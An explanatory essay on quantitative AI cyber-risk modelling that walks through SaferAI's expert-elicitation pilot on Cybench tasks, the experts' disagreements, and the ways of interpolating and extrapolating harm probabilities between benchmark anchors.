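# Asking experts for harm probabilities at a few benchmark scores and estimating the values in between

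## Why experts are asked about only a few scores

A quantitative risk model for artificial intelligence (AI) uses what an AI system can do to estimate harm, such as how much money criminals will extort from companies in a year. In some of these models, the probability of a harm depends on the system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with set rules for marking. Nobody has records of how often attacks succeed at each possible score, so the modellers ask experts about a few scores and estimate the values in between, by rounding to one of those scores or by fitting a curve. Climate researchers, earthquake engineers and people who build Bayesian networks (models that link uncertain quantities through tables of probabilities) face the same problem, and had ways of handling it before anyone modelled AI risk like this.

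### What a benchmark score measures

Several of the AI studies use a benchmark for hacking skill. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to break into deliberately flawed systems and retrieve a secret string, the flag. One task presents a login page with one-time passwords. Its source files leak the username and password, and a comparison bug lets the solver skip the one-time password. A program checks the submitted string and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved, so a system that finds 20 of the 40 flags scores 50%.

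Each task also has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the competition. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they rank the tasks by difficulty without depending on any AI system. When Zhang and colleagues tried eight language models in 2024, the models solved no task above 11 minutes without hints, while most attempts at tasks of 11 minutes or less succeeded. Newer models solve far more, but that pattern is much of the reason later researchers trust first-solve time as a measure of difficulty. The measure is rough, since some tasks take people a long time only because they are tedious, and the fastest team may be very different from a typical one.

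A score of 50% does not mean that attacks made with the system's help succeed half the time. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most competition tasks exercise one skill in a self-contained puzzle, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together. Zhang and colleagues accept this but still think that well-chosen tasks are effective proxies for real hacking. The outcome of an attack also depends heavily on things the test leaves out, including who attacks and how well the target defends itself. Equal increases in score need not mean equal increases in harm either. Five percentage points on Cybench are two tasks, and solving two easy ones probably helps a criminal less than solving the two hardest.

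Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They find that many of the thresholds at which companies and governments declare an AI system too dangerous rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence.

### From a score to an amount of harm

Modellers deal with part of this gap by splitting the harm into risk factors, which are quantities or probabilities that someone can estimate one at a time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, uses four factors for deliberate misuse: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly harm.

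harm = attackers × attempts × chance of success × damage

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each try four times a year to extort money from a small company. One attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $20 million a year.

The chance of success is usually itself a product of probabilities, because an attack is a chain of steps and each step has a probability that assumes the earlier ones worked. Splitting the attack into more steps makes each question easier to answer and shows which step holds attackers back. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who judge narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, and their combined answers may then describe no coherent attack. The separate factors also do not influence one another in the SaferAI calculation, although one would expect more people to take up a crime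 once it starts to succeed more often.

Every factor needs a baseline, which is its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), who applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, specify that any AI attackers have in the baseline world could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. They take the baseline values from historical rates and case studies, mostly a few years old, and argue that AI was too weak at the time to have distorted them much. As support, they cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved five of Cybench's 40 tasks (12.5%) in May 2024, a low score but not zero.

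Because so much depends on the baselines, SaferAI had specialists review them. It tested one reviewer by inserting false values and justifications for three of the twelve probabilities on his list, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

Uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers use an AI system of a stated capability. If a system raises the extortionists' chance of success from 20% to 35%, the uplift on that factor is 15 percentage points, and the yearly damage rises from $20 million to $35 million. If the same system also lets each group make six attempts instead of four, the effects multiply and the damage reaches $52.5 million. Small disagreements about single factors can therefore lead to large disagreements about the total.

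Modellers often combine the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. A node may have a few discrete states, such as "success" and "failure", and a table or function gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes with arrows pointing to it. When somebody learns the state of one node, the software recalculates the probabilities of the others. In the SaferAI cyber models, the benchmark result is a node at the start of the network, and each of its states is a capability level. The modeller can fix one level or, when unsure how capable a system is, spread probability over several. Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks for AI risk, but warn that success-or-failure nodes leave out partial successes and that a network becomes outdated unless someone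 keeps revising both its structure and its numbers.

### How experts produce the numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts when data are missing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The SaferAI studies follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version from conservation science and biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, is the protocol's manual.

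Experts begin by investigating. They clear up what the question means and then, each in private, write down the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The order matters. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, which is a case of anchoring bias, the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink the intervals to a common level before comparing them. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and common level S, the limits become

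B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

If an expert guesses 35%, gives limits of 26% and 50%, and is 60% confident in those limits, widening them to the 80% level gives an interval of 23% to 55%. Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question for the probability of a single event, because experts would have to say how sure they are of their own degree of belief. In the method paper, however, Murray and colleagues keep it for every factor.

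The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, but they don't have to agree. The purpose is to share evidence and find out whether people read the question differently. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One participant's answer was so high that the first-round average came to 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14.

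Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these, typically by averaging the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Hemming and colleagues prefer this method because it is simple, but they acknowledge growing evidence against it. Analyses of 73 earlier elicitation studies found that it did worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

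The AI studies depart from the manual in a way that matters for the results. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because experts drift towards any figure they see, even an irrelevant one. SaferAI's experts get base rates and incident reports from the start, and in its first pilot they also got the baseline probability. It is hard to see how to ask about an uplift without giving the baseline, but giving it may pull the experts' answers towards it.

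Experts are asked about only a few scores mainly because all this takes time. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Cybench has 41 possible results, from no tasks solved to all 40. Asking about the four factors of the extortion model at each result would mean 164 questions for every expert, which would take more than eight full days before any discussion, and real models have more than four factors. Asking at three scores would take 12 questions. Extra questions could probably add only so much, too, since few people could say how an attacker's chances differ between a system that solves 23 tasks and one that solves 24.

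One could instead ask experts about a particular system, giving them everything known about it. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues consider two kinds of evidence that suit this approach: red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. They judge both more comprehensive than benchmarks, but expensive and soon obsolete, because the results apply to only one model. A table that maps benchmark results to probabilities can be reused for the next system without consulting the experts again, but it requires them to infer the probability of a crime from a system's performance on puzzles.

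### Anchors and the choices around them

Anchors are the few benchmark results for which experts give a probability. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias. Anchors come in three common forms.

The SaferAI studies define an anchor by the hardest task a system can solve. They show the expert a task and ask what value a risk factor would take if attackers had a system that could solve that task but nothing harder. In the pilot, some experts were unsure whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and they answered on different assumptions. The method paper now specifies that the system solves the task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, and mostly fails at anything harder. An expert can study a concrete task and infer what else such a system could do. But the definition assumes that a system able to solve one task can also solve all easier ones, and a real system may fail an easy task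 and solve a hard one.

Other anchors are percentage scores, as in "if a model scores above X, expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". Developers publish percentages, so these anchors are easy to compare with a real system's score. But a percentage makes it harder for the expert to picture what a system can do, because two systems can both score 50% by solving entirely different halves of the benchmark.

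An anchor can also be a milestone, a description in words of something a system makes possible. Jackson and colleagues list many from company safety policies. Amazon's, for instance, describes a system that would enable someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Such policies use milestones to trigger safeguards, which requires no probability, but an elicitor can ask experts how likely a harm would be if a system reached one. Murray and colleagues describe forecasts by Righetti, and by Halstead and Righetti, of how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Milestones are more directly related to the harm than puzzles are, but they have no scale, so nobody can say what would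 be halfway between two of them.

Whichever form they use, modellers must decide how many anchors to have, where to put them, whether they describe real or imagined systems, and how to fill the gaps. The extortion model shows why these choices matter. Suppose the modeller chooses three tasks, with first-solve times of 10 minutes, one hour and eight hours, and the experts' estimates of the chance of success average 24%, 35% and 60%, against the baseline of 20%. With the other factors unchanged, each percentage point is worth $1 million a year.

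Suppose the hardest task a new system can solve has a first-solve time of three hours. Rounding down to the one-hour anchor gives 35%, and rounding up to the next anchor gives 60%. Interpolation, which means estimating a value between anchors, gives 42% along a straight line if the scale is in minutes. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the time counts as an equal step, it gives 48%. The estimate of yearly damage therefore ranges from $35 million to $60 million depending on the method, even though the experts' answers are the same.

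The number of anchors also affects the estimate. If the modeller had left out the one-hour task, the straight line in minutes would have given 37% instead of 42%. SaferAI aims for about five anchors, picking tasks at even intervals in the difficulty ranking and swapping a task for a neighbour when that adds a new skill. Even spacing in rank is a reasonable default, but if the experts' probabilities jump between two anchors, the estimates won't show where.

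Whether the anchors describe real systems depends on when the experts are asked. If the best available system solves tasks of up to one hour, experts can try out something like the lower two anchors but have to imagine the eight-hour one. SaferAI's experts will almost always have to imagine some systems, because SaferAI picks only benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. So the cyber report gives results for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical system at saturation, the point at which AI solves nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, or all of them up to the hardest anchor. Real systems can reach an imagined anchor within months, and the experts will have given their estimate for it before anyone had seen such a system.

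Beyond the scores experts were asked about, the modeller has to extrapolate. If a system solved a task that took the fastest team 20 hours, extending the straight line in minutes would put the extortionists' chance of success at 103%. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which is one reason to prefer a curve that flattens as it rises.

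## The 2025 Cybench workshop with five tasks

SaferAI first tried out anchors on human experts in a pilot study that Murray and colleagues published in March 2025. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity specialists looked at five Cybench tasks and estimated, for each one, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if it had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. The results come from only five people, but the paper includes their individual estimates and many of their notes, so readers can follow fairly closely how the experts arrived at their probabilities and where they disagreed.

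### One step of one attack

The scenario is an attack on a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US corporations. A criminal group sends emails tailored to particular employees, gets into the company's systems, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues split this scenario into six factors: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting in, the chance of developing and deploying the malware, the chance of then achieving the group's aims, and the damage.

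The experts estimated only the malware step, which the team chose because it is closely related to coding, a skill that several benchmarks test. In the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers report that experts at their workshops found such narrow questions easier, but the researchers aren't sure the gain remains once the separate answers are put back into a larger model.

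The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in another study, which was unpublished when the pilot came out, so readers could not check the figure.

The experts also had to assume that the criminals had full access to the AI system, either because they had bypassed its safeguards or because they had a copy of the model itself. The probability of getting such access could matter a lot, but the workshop left it out. If a system raised the chance of success to 70%, but only half of all groups could get access to it and the rest stayed at 25%, the chance across all groups would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25%, or 47.5%.

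### Five tasks and one question

Murray and colleagues looked for mainly offensive tasks that related to creating malware and together covered the full range of difficulty, as measured by first-solve time. They picked It Has Begun (7 minutes), Network Tools (42 minutes), Unbreakable (123 minutes), Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) and Frog WAF (330 minutes).

These tasks meet the criteria only roughly. It Has Begun is a forensics exercise, which sounds more like a defender's work than an attacker's. The range also stops at Frog WAF, at five and a half hours, because the team considered the four longer tasks among Cybench's 40 less relevant to malware. Ranking tasks by first-solve time also means comparing times from different competitions, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult.

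The experts received a short description of each task and the skills it requires. Cybench had descriptions for only some of its tasks, so the team wrote new ones for all five with help from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of Cybench's creators reviewed the new descriptions.

The experts were asked for the probability that the malicious actor would succeed in creating malware with the help of the large language model (LLM), "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

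Without the condition at the end, an expert wouldn't know whether a task such as Network Tools was the hardest a system could solve or trivial for it. The condition works only if real systems solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty. As evidence that they do, Murray and colleagues cite tests of five models from 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Of the 14 tasks with first-solve times up to 32 minutes, every model solved at least 11 on every attempt. The models solved only a few of the tasks with longer times, and less reliably.

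In these tests, It Has Begun was well within reach of the models of the time, while the other four anchor tasks stood for systems more capable than any tested. One expert noted that existing systems could already do more than solve It Has Begun, so if that level of capability gave criminals a big advantage, one would expect to see some effect in real attacks. The expert's final answer was 28%, barely above the baseline. Nobody could make this check for the harder tasks.

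### From eleven acceptances to five sets of answers

Murray and colleagues invited twenty people from think tanks, universities, research labs and governments. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven people answered every question. The team learned in conversations after the workshop that two of the seven had misread the question, so it dropped their answers and kept the other five.

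Matching the published table of estimates to this account takes some guesswork. The table has seven rows, and the two that stop after the second task probably belong to the people who left early. If so, the table omits the answers of the two who misread the question, and readers can't tell how much removing those answers changed the results. Pierre-François Gimenez, one of the paper's authors, is also listed as a workshop participant, so the panel was not fully independent of the people who designed the study.

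The organisers split the participants into two groups, because groups larger than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in each. Both groups followed the same procedure with the same material, spending 15 minutes on each task. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and write an estimate with a short reason. They then spent five minutes reviewing and discussing one another's estimates with a moderator, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own.

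This is a simplified version of the IDEA protocol. The pilot's table gives one percentage per expert in each round, without lower and upper limits, so the results show how much the experts disagreed, but not how unsure each one was.

### What the experts answered

The table gives the final estimates in percent, after discussion. Experts 1 to 4 were in group A and experts 5 to 7 in group B.

| Expert | It Has Begun (7 min) | Network Tools (42 min) | Unbreakable (123 min) | Just Another Pickle Jail (244 min) | Frog WAF (330 min) |
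|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 28 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 (A) | 29 | 41 | – | – | – |
| 3 (A) | 28 | 35 | 32 | 55 | 70 |
| 4 (A) | 28 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| 5 (B) | 25.5 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| 6 (B) | 30 | 28 | – | – | – |
| 7 (B) | 25.5 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 38 |

Murray and colleagues report that the AI systems of the time raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a system that saturates Cybench raises it to between 40% and 65%. Both ranges seem to come from a curve that the team fitted to the experts' answers. The first range must come from the curve, because the models' limit of about 32 minutes lies between two of the anchors.

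At Frog WAF, the hardest task, the experts held two fairly definite and very different views. Group A gave final answers of 70% to 75%, both remaining members of group B gave 38%, and nobody's answer was between 40% and 65%. Someone who sees only the upper range might think the experts were simply unsure.

The difference is large enough to change the conclusions of a risk model. If attacks of this kind cause $20 million of damage a year at the baseline and AI changes only the malware step, group B's answer would raise the damage to about $30 million a year, and group A's would raise it to between $56 million and $60 million.

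### Why the groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that solves complex technical problems would supply what they lack. Its members also found the harder tasks impressive and fairly close to the real work of developing malware. One member wrote that Just Another Pickle Jail involved many real-world constraints, which made it more realistic than the earlier tasks.

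Group B doubted that the competition tasks were very informative about real attacks. The group thought a system that solves isolated technical problems would help only a little with developing malware, which is "messy" and involves handling many connected problems at once. It also thought that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work. Expert 5 admitted they could not solve Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, but still gave the task only 33%, because building tools around a language model is hard.

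The groups mostly disagreed about what holds criminals back. A system that solves hard puzzles removes the main obstacle if that obstacle is technical skill, but not if it is fitting many pieces together in a defended network. No benchmark result can settle which obstacle is the main one. The gap between the groups grew with the difficulty of the task. Their answers were almost the same for It Has Begun, but the closest pair was 32 percentage points apart for Frog WAF.

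With only one conversation per group, the pilot can't show how much of the split came from the people and how much from the conversations. The discussions clearly moved some answers. For Just Another Pickle Jail, expert 3 first wrote 40%, while the other two in group A wrote 55% and 60%, and expert 3 moved up to 55% after the discussion. In group B, expert 5 wrote at the last task that the discussion had been a reason to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. But the groups' estimates already differed before they discussed the second task, when they had held only a warm-up and one short discussion. Most of group A's estimates come with written reasons, but in group B only expert 5 wrote any down, so readers mostly depend on the paper's summary of the discussion for that group's reasoning.

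Murray and colleagues suggest that the answers from group B, the sceptics, could serve as a conservative lower bound on uplift. If even the sceptics expect 38%, the true value is probably no lower. But group B was two people who had talked to each other and finished with identical answers on four of the five tasks. A more sceptical panel could have stayed closer to 25%.

Scepticism like group B's was not unusual among people who study these systems. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that measuring what a model can do is not enough without also analysing whether attackers would adopt it and how much harm they could do with it. Both took part in the workshop, but its estimates are anonymous, so readers can't tell which were theirs.

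A later study offers slight support for group A. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the pilot's questions to panels of language models instead of people. Each panel had five simulated experts with different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, who answered in two rounds. They calculate that the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average over the five tasks. The panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of group A on average, and the one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates. Both models' training data ended before the pilot's paper appeared, so neither could have learnt the answers from it.

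Still, nobody knows the true probabilities, so agreement with group A does not show that group A was right. The simulated experts are also much less independent than five people. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five roles with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points on average.

### What the question left open

The participants kept asking how well the company defends itself, how skilled the average criminal group is at using language models, and how much time the group has, none of which the scenario specified. An expert who imagines a poorly defended company and a patient attacker will give a higher estimate than one who imagines the opposite.

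The word "solve" was also unclear to some experts, who asked how reliably a system had to solve the task and whether it had one attempt or several. A system that solves a task on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is nearly as good as a reliable system for a criminal who can keep trying without consequences, but much worse if failed attempts alert the company's defenders.

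Experts also questioned the first-solve times, particularly for Unbreakable, because a task can take a long time when it is tedious or depends on a small piece of specialised knowledge. Expert 1 thought Unbreakable required less creativity than the previous task, Network Tools, and lowered the probability from 45% to 40%. Expert 3 lowered it from 35% to 32%, and expert 4 suspected that the solve time was misleading. Two of the five people therefore gave a lower probability as the benchmark difficulty rose. For Unbreakable, the language-model panels of Lorenz and Fritz gave 51% to 61%, against 30% to 39% for the human groups. Lorenz and Fritz think the inflated solve time may explain the difference.

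Another ambiguity appears in the experts' notes, although Murray and colleagues do not discuss it. In explaining the estimates for Network Tools and Unbreakable, expert 4 counted the help a system would give in spreading through the company's network, which belongs to the next step in the risk model. If other experts did the same and a later panel then estimated that next step, the full model would count the same help twice.

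The discussion corrected at least one apparent misunderstanding. Expert 6 first gave It Has Begun a probability of 75%, which is also the chance of failure at the baseline, and changed it to 30% after talking to the others. But the two people whose answers the team removed kept their misreading through all five tasks, so five minutes of discussion was evidently not always enough. The experts also had little time to read. Expert 4 called Just Another Pickle Jail very impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it.

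### The pull of a rising series

All participants saw the tasks in order from easiest to hardest. Some said afterwards that this order had inclined them to raise their estimate with each task, and Murray and colleagues list this upward bias among the study's limitations.

Group B's answers are consistent with such a habit. Expert 7's estimates rose slightly with every task, from 25.5% to 28%, 30%, 33% and 38%. But someone who sincerely believed that each harder task makes a system a little more useful would have given the same answers. Both groups worked through the tasks in the same order, so the data fit either explanation. Experts 1 and 3 lowered their estimates for Unbreakable, so any such habit did not determine every answer. A third group working from the hardest task down would have given some idea of the size of the effect, but there were too few participants to form one.

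### What the pilot can support

Murray and colleagues conclude that the method looks promising, but that scenarios need much more detail and experts need more time with them. They put most weight on the disagreement between the groups. They think the biggest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, rather than from a lack of measurements, and that more competition tasks won't reduce that uncertainty. They recommend combining methods with different weaknesses, studying why experts disagree about a test's validity, and using tests that resemble the harm more closely, such as uplift studies. They also want benchmark designers to give every task a difficulty measure, as Cybench does.

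These conclusions seem well founded. The authors also believe that the estimates could give indicative probabilities for future AI systems based on their Cybench scores. That is harder to accept with five respondents, because each person makes up a fifth of any average. At Frog WAF, the average would have been about 7 points lower if two members of group A and three of group B had stayed to the end, instead of three and two, even with no change in anyone's views.

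Murray and colleagues defend their small sample by citing research on the Delphi method, the older family of procedures to which IDEA belongs, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) found in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* that a small panel's answers were stable. But their panel had 23 members with similar training, who rated the importance of items on a scale from 1 to 4. They simulated larger panels by repeatedly drawing answers from the same 23 people, which can't reveal an opinion that none of them held. They also warn that the technique may be inaccurate for samples under 20.

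Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, drew random samples from three health research surveys with between 175 and 553 respondents, and counted how often the median rating of an item matched the one in the full survey. With 20 people, it matched for 68% of the items on average, and it took 60 people to reach about 80%. They tested no sample smaller than 20. Rating an item's importance differs from estimating a probability, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they give little reason to trust an average of five estimates.

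A larger panel would have shown how common each group's view is among specialists, but not which view is right. That depends on what limits criminals who write malware, and the experts were guessing about that too.

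## Drawing a curve through the workshop's five points

The workshop produced probabilities for five tasks, but the hardest task a new AI system solves will usually fall between two of them or beyond the last. Murray and colleagues published every estimate, so anyone can try different ways of estimating the missing values from the same answers. The calculations below use the final estimates of the five experts who answered every question, along with each task's place in the difficulty ranking from Murray and colleagues' later cyber report. That ranking has 42 tasks, two more than in the original Cybench paper, because the benchmark's online repository contains two extra.

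| Task | First-solve time | Place among 42 | Average of all five | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 7 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 17 | 36.0% | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 31 | 35.4% | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 36 | 48.2% | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 37 | 58.2% | 71.7% | 38.0% |

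The average falls slightly between the second and third tasks, from 36.0% to 35.4%, partly because experts 1 and 3 lowered their estimates for Unbreakable and partly because the averages leave out the two people who quit after the second task. With their answers included, the average for Network Tools is 35.6% and the dip shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. The methods treat this dip differently.

### Joining the points

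The simplest method draws a straight line between each pair of neighbouring anchors. If the experts gave p₁ at time t₁ and p₂ at time t₂, the estimate at a time t in between is

p = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

For a system whose hardest solved task has a first-solve time of three hours, this gives 35.4 + 12.8 × 57/121, or 41.4%. For the models of 2024, which reliably solved tasks of up to about 32 minutes, it gives 33.4%, inside the range of 30% to 35% that Murray and colleagues reported for them. The estimate always lies between the two neighbouring answers, and the method assumes only that the curve does nothing surprising between them. But straight lines reproduce the dip, so a system that progressed from 42-minute to two-hour tasks would appear to become slightly less useful to criminals. They also have sharp corners at the anchors, which are implausible but do little harm.

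A smooth curve removes the corners. The usual choice is a cubic polynomial in each gap, built so that neighbouring pieces meet with the same slope. Write h for the width of the gap, s for the fraction of it already covered, and m₁ and m₂ for the slopes at its two ends. Then

p = p₁(1 − 3s² + 2s³) + p₂(3s² − 2s³) + h·m₁(s − 2s² + s³) + h·m₂(s³ − s²).

The shape of the curve between the five points depends on its slope at each point. If the slope at each inner point is the average of the gradients on either side, the curve overshoots, rising to about 37% a little after the one-hour mark before falling. That peak is higher than the experts' average at either neighbouring task.

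The monotone cubic method of Fritsch and Carlson prevents this. It starts from the same average slopes, but sets the slope to zero wherever the gradient changes sign or the data are flat. In each remaining gap it divides the two end slopes by the gap's gradient, and if the squares of the two ratios add up to more than 9, it shrinks both slopes until the sum is 9. The resulting curve never rises or falls where the data do not. On the workshop's answers the slope becomes zero at both 42 and 123 minutes, so the curve rises slowly after Unbreakable and reaches only 39.7% at three hours. The curve still dips where the answers dip, so the name "monotone" is slightly misleading.

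Isotonic regression removes the dip by finding the values q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q₅ closest to the experts' averages p. These values minimize the sum of w(q − p)² over the anchors, where w is each anchor's weight. One can easily find them by hand by merging any value that is lower than the one before it with that earlier value, using their weighted average, and repeating until no value falls. With equal weights, 36.0% and 35.4% both become 35.7% and the other three values stay the same. The method doesn't estimate values between the anchors, so one still has to draw lines or a monotone cubic through the corrected values.

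The argument for forcing the values to rise with task difficulty comes from the wording of the question. By assumption, a system whose hardest solved task is Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, so it can't be less useful to an attacker than a system whose hardest solved task is Network Tools. Murray and colleagues make this argument in the cyber report, where simulated experts sometimes gave lower values for harder tasks. They also say the simulated experts' judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking.

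If Unbreakable took the fastest team two hours because it is tedious, as some workshop participants suspected, then it is in the wrong place on the axis. Moving it before Network Tools gives the series 27.0%, 35.4%, 36.0%, which rises without any averaging. Isotonic regression treats the dip as noise in the experts' answers, even if a misplaced anchor caused it. This hardly matters for a dip of about half a percentage point, but with a dip of ten points one would want to ask the experts before smoothing it.

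### Fitting a logistic curve

The methods so far need all five answers and give nothing beyond the last one. A logistic curve summarises the answers in two numbers and continues in both directions. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·t, or equivalently p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·t)).

Two points are enough to determine the curve. Fitting it to the first and last averages, with time in minutes, gives a of about −1.02 and b of about 0.0041, so each extra hour of first-solve time multiplies the odds of success by 1.28. For the three middle tasks, the curve gives 29.9%, 37.3% and 49.5%, while the experts' averages were 36.0%, 35.4% and 48.2%. The curve is six points too low for Network Tools and within two points for the other two, which is respectable given that it wasn't fitted to any of the three.

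A logistic curve always runs from 0% to 100%, so its lower end can fall below the baseline. In this scenario, criminals without useful AI already succeed 25% of the time, and a system that can solve an easy puzzle shouldn't lower that rate. The problem doesn't arise when time is measured in minutes, because first-solve times cannot be negative and the curve is still at 26.4% when it reaches zero. It does arise on a logarithmic scale, where zero minutes lies infinitely far to the left. There, the logistic curve through the same two averages falls below 25% for any task shorter than about five minutes, and gives 19% for the easiest task in Cybench, which took two minutes. If the curve uses each task's place in the ranking instead, the four easiest tasks all fall below the baseline.

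The natural correction is to build the baseline in as a floor and let the upper limit, c, differ from 100%:

p = 25% + (c − 25%)/(1 + e^−(a + b·t)).

This curve can approach 25% but never go below it. The ceiling also makes sense, because some defended networks may stay out of reach however well the attacker's AI solves puzzles, which is close to what group B believed about the whole exercise. But the curve now has three numbers to estimate from five averages, and the third, the ceiling, is nearly impossible to determine. With time in minutes, least-squares fits with the ceiling fixed at 60%, 70% and 100% miss the five averages by about 3, 2.5 and 2.5 percentage points (root mean square). A ceiling of 60% therefore fits slightly worse, and the data can't distinguish 70% from 100%. For a task of ten hours, though, the curves with ceilings of 70% and 100% give 69% and 89%.

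The average would rise more slowly as it neared a ceiling, but it is still rising faster at the last anchor. It rises by 10.6 points per 100 minutes between Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail, and by 11.6 between Just Another Pickle Jail and Frog WAF. The experts were never asked about a system strong enough to show whether, or where, they think the benefit levels off, so any ceiling an analyst reports from these data mostly reflects the analyst's own starting assumption.

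How much does all this matter inside the range the experts covered? For the system that solves tasks of up to three hours, the estimates are:

| Method | Time in minutes | Logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 41% | 43% |
| Monotone cubic | 40% | 40% |
| Logistic through first and last averages | 43% | 53% |
| Logistic fitted to all five averages | 43% | 47% |
| Logistic with 25% floor and 70% ceiling | 42% | 46% |

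With time in minutes, the choice of method changes the estimate by about three points. Straight lines through the two groups' separate averages give 48% for group A and 31% for group B, so the experts' disagreement changes the estimate several times more than the choice of curve does. The logistic curve on a logarithmic scale gives an outlier of 53% because it fits badly. At Unbreakable it gives 50%, about 14 points above the experts' estimate.

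No single family of curves is likely to suit every step of an attack. In a later SaferAI workshop on ransomware, Murray and colleagues report that the experts' estimates for getting into the network stayed flat, jumped, and then flattened again as the tasks got harder, like a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling. The estimates for gaining administrator rights rose slightly, in a roughly straight line, and those for the final damaging step were flat and then rose sharply, with no sign of a ceiling. With about five anchors per factor, a modeller can't reliably tell these shapes apart from the numbers alone, and would do better to ask the experts about the shape directly.

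### Minutes, doublings or places in the ranking

The choice of horizontal axis deserves more attention than the choice of curve because it determines the estimates beyond the last anchor. The workshop's last anchor was Frog WAF, so any probability for a system that solves Cybench's hardest task, at 24 hours and 54 minutes, must be extrapolated.

| Horizontal axis | Straight line through the last two averages | Logistic through first and last averages | Logistic fitted to all five averages |
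|---|---|---|---|
| First-solve time in minutes | 194% | 99% | 99% |
| Logarithm of first-solve time | 108% | 70% | 62% |
| Place among the 42 tasks | 108% | 63% | 54% |

Straight lines give impossible probabilities on every axis. The logistic curves all give possible ones, but their estimates range from just over 50% to near certainty, even though they all use the same expert answers.

An equal step means something different on each axis. Measured in minutes, the hardest task is more than 19 hours beyond Frog WAF, and if each hour multiplies the odds by 1.28, 19 hours multiply them by more than 100. On the logarithmic scale, each doubling of the time multiplies the odds by 1.27, and the two tasks are only about 2.2 doublings apart. By rank, the hardest task is five steps beyond Frog WAF, and each step multiplies the odds by 1.05.

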